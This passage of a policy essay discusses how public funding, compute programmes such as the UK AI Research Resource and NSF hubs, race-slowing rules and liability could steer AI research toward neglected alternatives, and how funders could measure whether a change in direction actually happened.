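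When a successor technology is neglected, the simplest remedy is to support people whose income does not depend on today's customers. The OECD essay recommends that funders look for projects outside deep learning, tolerate failure and recruit a wider range of people. It also recommends new benchmarks for qualities such as energy use, which could help a young method earn credit before it matches the established one's accuracy.

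### What public money buys in AI

An unfashionable approach to AI needs people and computing power, and most academics have little computing power. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) argue in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* that the American government should fund a broad range of basic research, including alternatives to the predominant models. They write that nobody can predict the next breakthrough and that companies are unlikely to pay for ideas that are hard to sell.

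Reinforcement learning is the best example for supporters of long-term funding. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, did much of the foundational work decades before the field became central to commercial AI, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported Barto with grants. The example shows that long-term funding can succeed, but not how often it does.

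Recent programmes are small by the standards of the industry.

| Programme | Announced funding | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource, first stage | £250 million | Supercomputers at Cambridge and Bristol |
| UK AI Research Resource, expansion | More than £1 billion | Twenty times the capacity by 2030 |
| US state and regional AI hubs | $100 million | Computing and data for researchers, students and teachers |
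| US awards to UC San Diego | Nearly $60 million | A data platform and a centre that connects researchers to computing power |

The British figures come from Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. NSF announced the hubs in August 2026, and Hoke (2026), in *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, describes the San Diego awards. The data platform gets $24.5 million of the San Diego money. The rest funds the operations centre of the National AI Research Resource, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with a partner in Texas, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*.

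Taufer and colleagues cite reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to develop. The entire hubs programme would therefore have paid for about one such model. OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion was as much as 400 times the size of the programme.

Most of this public money is also not meant to change the direction of AI research. NSF describes the hubs as a way to advance science with AI, so a biologist who runs a language model on her data is an intended user. Philanthropic money often has a similar purpose. In November 2026 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois joined the Schmidt Science Computing Network, which it presents as a way to expand computing for scientific discovery (NCSA, 2026). Such programmes may help biology a great deal while spreading the dominant approach to AI further. If their machines use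 the same kinds of chips as the companies do, they will also favour the methods that already run well on those chips.

The first evaluation of the British programme does not show whether it changed anyone's approach. According to Salmon, the consultancy London Economics found that researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects, and about two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. But these users had received free computing time, so they had reason to praise it. The contract notice, BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, lists access, scientific output, skills, adoption and safety as topics to evaluate, but not the variety of approaches.

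Some governments support unfashionable work directly, as China's does through the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. A computing programme could do the same by reserving a share of its computer time for methods that few researchers use.

### Slowing the race

Slowing everyone down equally would not make companies choose better projects. If the vaccine and the drug each took twice as long, three companies would still prefer the drug, and the bonus needed to keep them on the vaccine would rise from 0.05 to 0.10. A general pause in AI might make the field safer or give people time to think, but it would improve the field's direction only through what people did with that time.

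Slowing only the quick project can work. Suppose compulsory tests lengthened the drug's average development time from six months to eight and did not affect the vaccine. All three companies would then choose the vaccine, and society would get 12.5 instead of 10.7, even though the drug would take longer to develop.

In AI, a limit on the computing power used in any one training run might slow the largest transformers more than methods that need less computing. But it could stop an alternative from getting the large test that would persuade people to take it seriously. To avoid this, the limit would need an exception for unfamiliar designs, which would give companies a reason to describe their designs as unfamiliar.

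Enforcement is also difficult. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even rivals willing to stop may not do so unless each can soon see that the other has stopped.

Another option is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Gans, in *Regulating the direction of innovation*, models two competing technologies whose dangers are uncertain, and finds that the market puts too much research into the leading one. In most of the cases he considers, liability after the event works better than restrictions beforehand, though this depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits. With liability, regulators do not have to guess in advance which technology is dangerous. But it is much less effective against a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, since the company could pay for only part of the damage.

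### How remedies go wrong

**The government may back a poor alternative.** Bryan and colleagues reply that people often know which inventions would be most valuable, as they did with Covid-19 vaccines. This reply is weaker for AI, where experts disagree about whether any alternative is better than the transformer. A stronger argument is that a funder can buy insurance without picking the winner, by backing a few approaches that would fail for different reasons. It should expect most of them to fail.

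**The money may be spread too thinly.** If a $100 million programme supported fifty groups equally, each would get $2 million, a fiftieth of the reported cost of GPT-4. Supporting three or four groups properly would test fewer ideas but might give a clear answer about each. The support also has to continue, because Taufer and colleagues warn that chips bought in a one-off purchase soon become obsolete. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the British machine in Bristol fell from 11th to 15th in a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and the one in Cambridge fell from 92nd to 117th.

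British demand for AI computing is also growing. A report that Salmon describes forecasts a rise of about thirtyfold by 2031, while the government plans a twentyfold increase in public capacity by 2030. Taufer and colleagues accept that government cannot compete with industry and should not try. They propose the more realistic aim of supporting work on problems that large companies cannot or will not address.

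**Support may not reach the intended recipients.** London Economics found enough capacity for everyone in the programme's early phase, but signs of strain have appeared since a government-backed venture fund began giving start-ups time on the machines. Start-ups may use that time well, but those with investors to satisfy are unlikely to spend it on a method that needs ten years. Money reserved for universities can also miss the intended recipients, since some of the universities that work most closely with companies do unusually narrow research. According to the OECD essay, policymakers often lack the expertise to choose among technologies and are also tempted by quick results. Independent reviewers could help supply the missing expertise, provided they don't all come from the dominant approach.

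**Work on the best approach may slow down.** This is a serious drawback while language models are improving so quickly, and it gets worse as more people move to other approaches. In the example of ten teams and two methods, suppose the favourite method would succeed in a year with all ten teams. Moving one team to the reserve method delays that success by about six weeks, and splitting the teams evenly delays it by a year.

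### What would show a change of direction

A funder can announce a hundred projects on alternatives and still change very little. Suppose fifty of the teams only retitled existing work, and thirty would have found funding elsewhere. Of the remaining twenty, five left another neglected approach to apply. The programme has then added a net total of only fifteen projects on alternatives.

The best way to find the real number is to choose at random among applications that are good enough to fund, then follow both the successful and unsuccessful applicants. If a lottery is unacceptable, the funder can compare applicants who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly failed. Either comparison needs many projects. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent in the share of researchers using an unusual method, a study would need about 430 in each group. The British programme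 had 414 university projects in total, so several countries might have to pool their results.

Reviewers should classify each project by purpose and method before and after funding, without knowing who received a grant. They should look at the code and experiments, because titles and abstracts are the easiest parts to change. Diversity indices for the whole field are not sensitive enough for this, since fifteen extra projects among tens of thousands of papers would barely change them.

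| Time after funding | Sign of a real change | Sign of relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | New teams form, and existing ones start experiments they had not planned | The same teams run the same code under new titles |
| 3 to 5 years | Teams train students, maintain software and complete a large test | People return to the dominant approach when the grant ends |
| 10 years or more | Other groups adopt the method, or could switch to it quickly if they had to | Only grant holders use it |

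The right waiting time depends on the technology. Donald (2023), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, studies the move to clean energy and finds that the speed of a change in direction depends on how easily users can substitute one technology for another and how much knowledge about one helps with the rest. A new language model design might therefore show results in three years if it can reuse existing data, chips and training software, but it might show nothing useful for ten years if it needs its own chips.

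A long wait can also become an excuse for funding a method indefinitely. A funder can avoid this by setting targets for how fast the method improves rather than for its current score. A method that started far behind but is catching up after five years deserves another grant, but the money should go to something else if the method is falling further behind despite a fair test on suitable hardware.

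The funder should choose some measures of success to fit the problem it was trying to fix. If the problem was strategic racing, a remedy that works should lead companies to drop fewer slow projects when a rival appears. If it was crowding, there should be fewer duplicate results, and somebody should be working on the neglected problems. The funder should also track progress on the dominant approach to see how much the change has slowed it.

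Rejected applications are also worth keeping, because they are the closest thing a funder has to a list of inventions that people could have made but did not.
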